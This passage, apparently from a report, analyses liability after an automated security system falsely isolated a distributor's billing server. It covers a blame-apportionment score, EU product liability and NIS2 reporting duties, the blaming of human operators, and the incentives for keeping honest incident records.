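$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_t \notin \mathrm{ODD}_{sec}] + \beta\,(1 - P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{due-care conditions breached}]$$

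Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term applies when an action $a_t$ is outside the envelope. The second rises as the probability of timely human intervention, $P_{\text{int}}$, falls. The third applies when there is a material breach of the seven due-care conditions for certification. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term contributes.

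Suppose all three weights are 1, the intervention probability estimated from the distributor's drills is 0.8, and the distributor breached none of the due-care conditions. The score is then 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. The 0.8 is how likely a timely override was before the incident, so the analyst's success that night does not change it. A badly prepared company that got lucky would still get a high score.

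Kang and colleagues intend the score to structure the review of evidence, since each term corresponds to a set of documents. Here the first term contributes 1 of the total 1.2, so the investigator should start with the envelope and its history. The score does not set damages or measure the vendor's share, and a score of 2.4 would not mean twice the compensation.

The weights are a policy choice, and they can change which of two incidents looks worse. For example, a second incident in which the action was inside the envelope but the intervention probability was only 0.1 scores 0.9 with equal weights, less than the migration's 1.2. If a regulator doubles $\beta$ because it cares more about human control, the second incident scores 1.8 and the migration 1.4. Whoever sets the weights should therefore do so before an incident, so that the choice isn't influenced by whom the weights favour.

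The third term also depends on whether isolating the billing server counts as reversible or high-impact. For high-impact actions, the due-care conditions require timely human review, and a probability of 0.8 would fall short of the default pass mark of 0.95. The score would arguably rise to 2.2, with the same weakness counted twice. The line is hard to draw even for Kang and colleagues. In their scenario, the system also freezes the account that the service runs under, and they class the whole response as reversible, but their definitions give freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action.

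Their evaluation is analytic and includes no field measurements. They worked through two imagined failures and derived the audit results from their own assumptions. It is unknown whether two investigators using the matrix would agree, or whether their findings would be fairer than those of an ordinary review.

### What an injured customer could claim

Courts may well use the records behind this score, but they will not use the score itself. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's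 government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems and software that customers use as an online service, which can fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A substantial update can bring older software under the directive, because the updated version counts as newly supplied.

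The limits on recoverable loss exclude most of what the migration incident would cost:

| Loss | Recoverable from the vendor under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A customer who cannot top up a meter loses power and falls on dark stairs | Possibly, as personal injury |
| A household's frozen food spoils | Possibly, as damage to private property |
| A butcher's stock spoils | No, because the butcher uses it only for business |
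| A customer pays a late fee | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The distributor's billing records become corrupted | No, because they are professional data |
| The distributor loses revenue | No, because only natural persons can claim |

The distributor would have to recover its own losses through its contract with the vendor or under other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over these calls.

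The customer who fell would have to prove the injury, a defect in the software and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning in the manual that the system may isolate servers during migrations would not by itself make a defective product safe.

Once the customer has made a plausible case, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile documents specially, and the court can protect trade secrets. But the best evidence, the audit trail, belongs to the distributor. If the customer sues only the vendor, the distributor is a third party, and the European Union leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

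Courts presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Lacking a logging function that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule. That could matter for a high-risk version that can block grid commands, but not for the version that isolated the billing server.

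A further presumption applies in complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the customer needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, and a full record of the decision would be its best way to do so.

The outdated calendar would not reduce what the vendor owes the customer, because under European Union rules a third party's contribution to the damage does not lower a manufacturer's liability. The vendor may be able to recover part of the payment from the distributor under national law, but its contract with the distributor cannot limit the customer's claim.

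Customers generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market or substantially modified. The distributor should therefore keep the complete incident file much longer than its ordinary logs.

### Reporting and management duties

The distributor may have to report what happened even though no attacker was involved. The NIS2 Directive (European Union, 2022) defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A false isolation meets that definition because it makes a service unavailable.

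The duty to report covers only significant incidents, which are those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Half an hour without payments might not qualify by itself, but the loss of electricity to prepayment customers could. If the distributor is unsure, it should report the incident.

The early warning, due within 24 hours, must indicate, where applicable, whether the distributor suspects a malicious act. The distributor does not have to name a culprit at this stage, when the investigator may still be ruling out an intruder. It can correct its first assessment in the 72-hour notification, and the investigator's findings on the cause go in the final report. The distributor should also tell its customers promptly, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect their service.

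These procedures may change. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced member states' negotiating position on simpler rules for reporting cyber incidents, but these rules are not yet law.

NIS2 also requires the distributor's board to approve the measures for managing cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out and attend training. Member states must ensure that board members can be held liable if the company breaches its risk-management duties. One false isolation does not prove such a breach. The incident would be more serious if the board had approved automatic containment without asking what information the system relied on, or had ignored earlier failures of the calendar link.

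### Blaming the person at the console

The audit trail records "Override: none" for the minute of the countdown. A manager reading this in a hurry could wrongly record a finding that the analyst failed to stop the isolation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for failures over which that operator had little control. The operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that should have kept running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the relevant tank, and the readings they used instead were wrong.

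The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off while Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but argues that these perceptions can influence official findings. The main counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public largely blamed the machine, partly because the technicians could not see that it was malfunctioning and partly because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known. The distributor should therefore avoid naming an individual in its first public statement.

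The apportionment formula offers some protection, because a low chance of intervention raises the organisation's score and not the analyst's. Better protection comes from records of the conditions the analyst worked under:

- what the screen displayed, and for how long;
- how many other cases the analyst had open;
- what the contract allowed the analyst to do;
- how often staff on the same shift succeeded in drills for that action;
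- who set the staffing level and the length of the countdown, and whether anyone had warned that these were inadequate.

With these records, investigators can see that "Override: none" means an analyst had one minute to judge a case that takes six minutes, and did not know about the migration. If the records instead showed that the analyst knew about the migration, had time to act and ignored the countdown, they would justify criticism, and investigators should include it in the finding.

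Even when operators are protected, someone should still be responsible. Ghanem describes a danger that the philosopher Matthias called the responsibility gap, in which it gets harder to hold any person fairly responsible for a system's behaviour as that behaviour depends more on training. Ghanem's accountable owner can fill that gap only if they have real authority over the system and enough information, competence and time to exercise it. At the distributor, the executive who approved version 12 fits that description much better than the analyst.

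### Whether liability discourages honest records

If courts and regulators can use these records, staff may become less willing to write things down. An engineer who notices that the calendar link is unreliable might tell a colleague instead of filing a report. Managers might shorten retention periods or send every review through a lawyer.

This is much less of a problem for automatic records, because the software writes them before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. It mainly concerns warnings, interview notes and post-incident reviews, which often explain why a known fault wasn't repaired.

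Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, the mere act of notification must not increase an organisation's liability. This removes one reason to hide an incident, but it does not guarantee that courts will disregard the facts in the report.

Product liability law gives vendors a reason to disclose the records they have, since withholding them can lead a court to presume a defect. It gives them less reason to create records, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence they already have. A vendor that never tested its system on migrations, for example, has no test report to disclose. Mandatory logging partly solves this problem, and the distributor can do more by requiring specific tests and records in the purchase contract.

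Courts must also consider legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The distributor can reasonably keep legal advice separate from the factual timeline, but it should not send the timeline through a lawyer just to hide it. It can also promise not to discipline staff for promptly reported honest mistakes, with exceptions for deliberate harm and falsified records. The promise would not bind a court, but an engineer deciding whether to report a faulty calendar link probably worries more about the employer than about a court.
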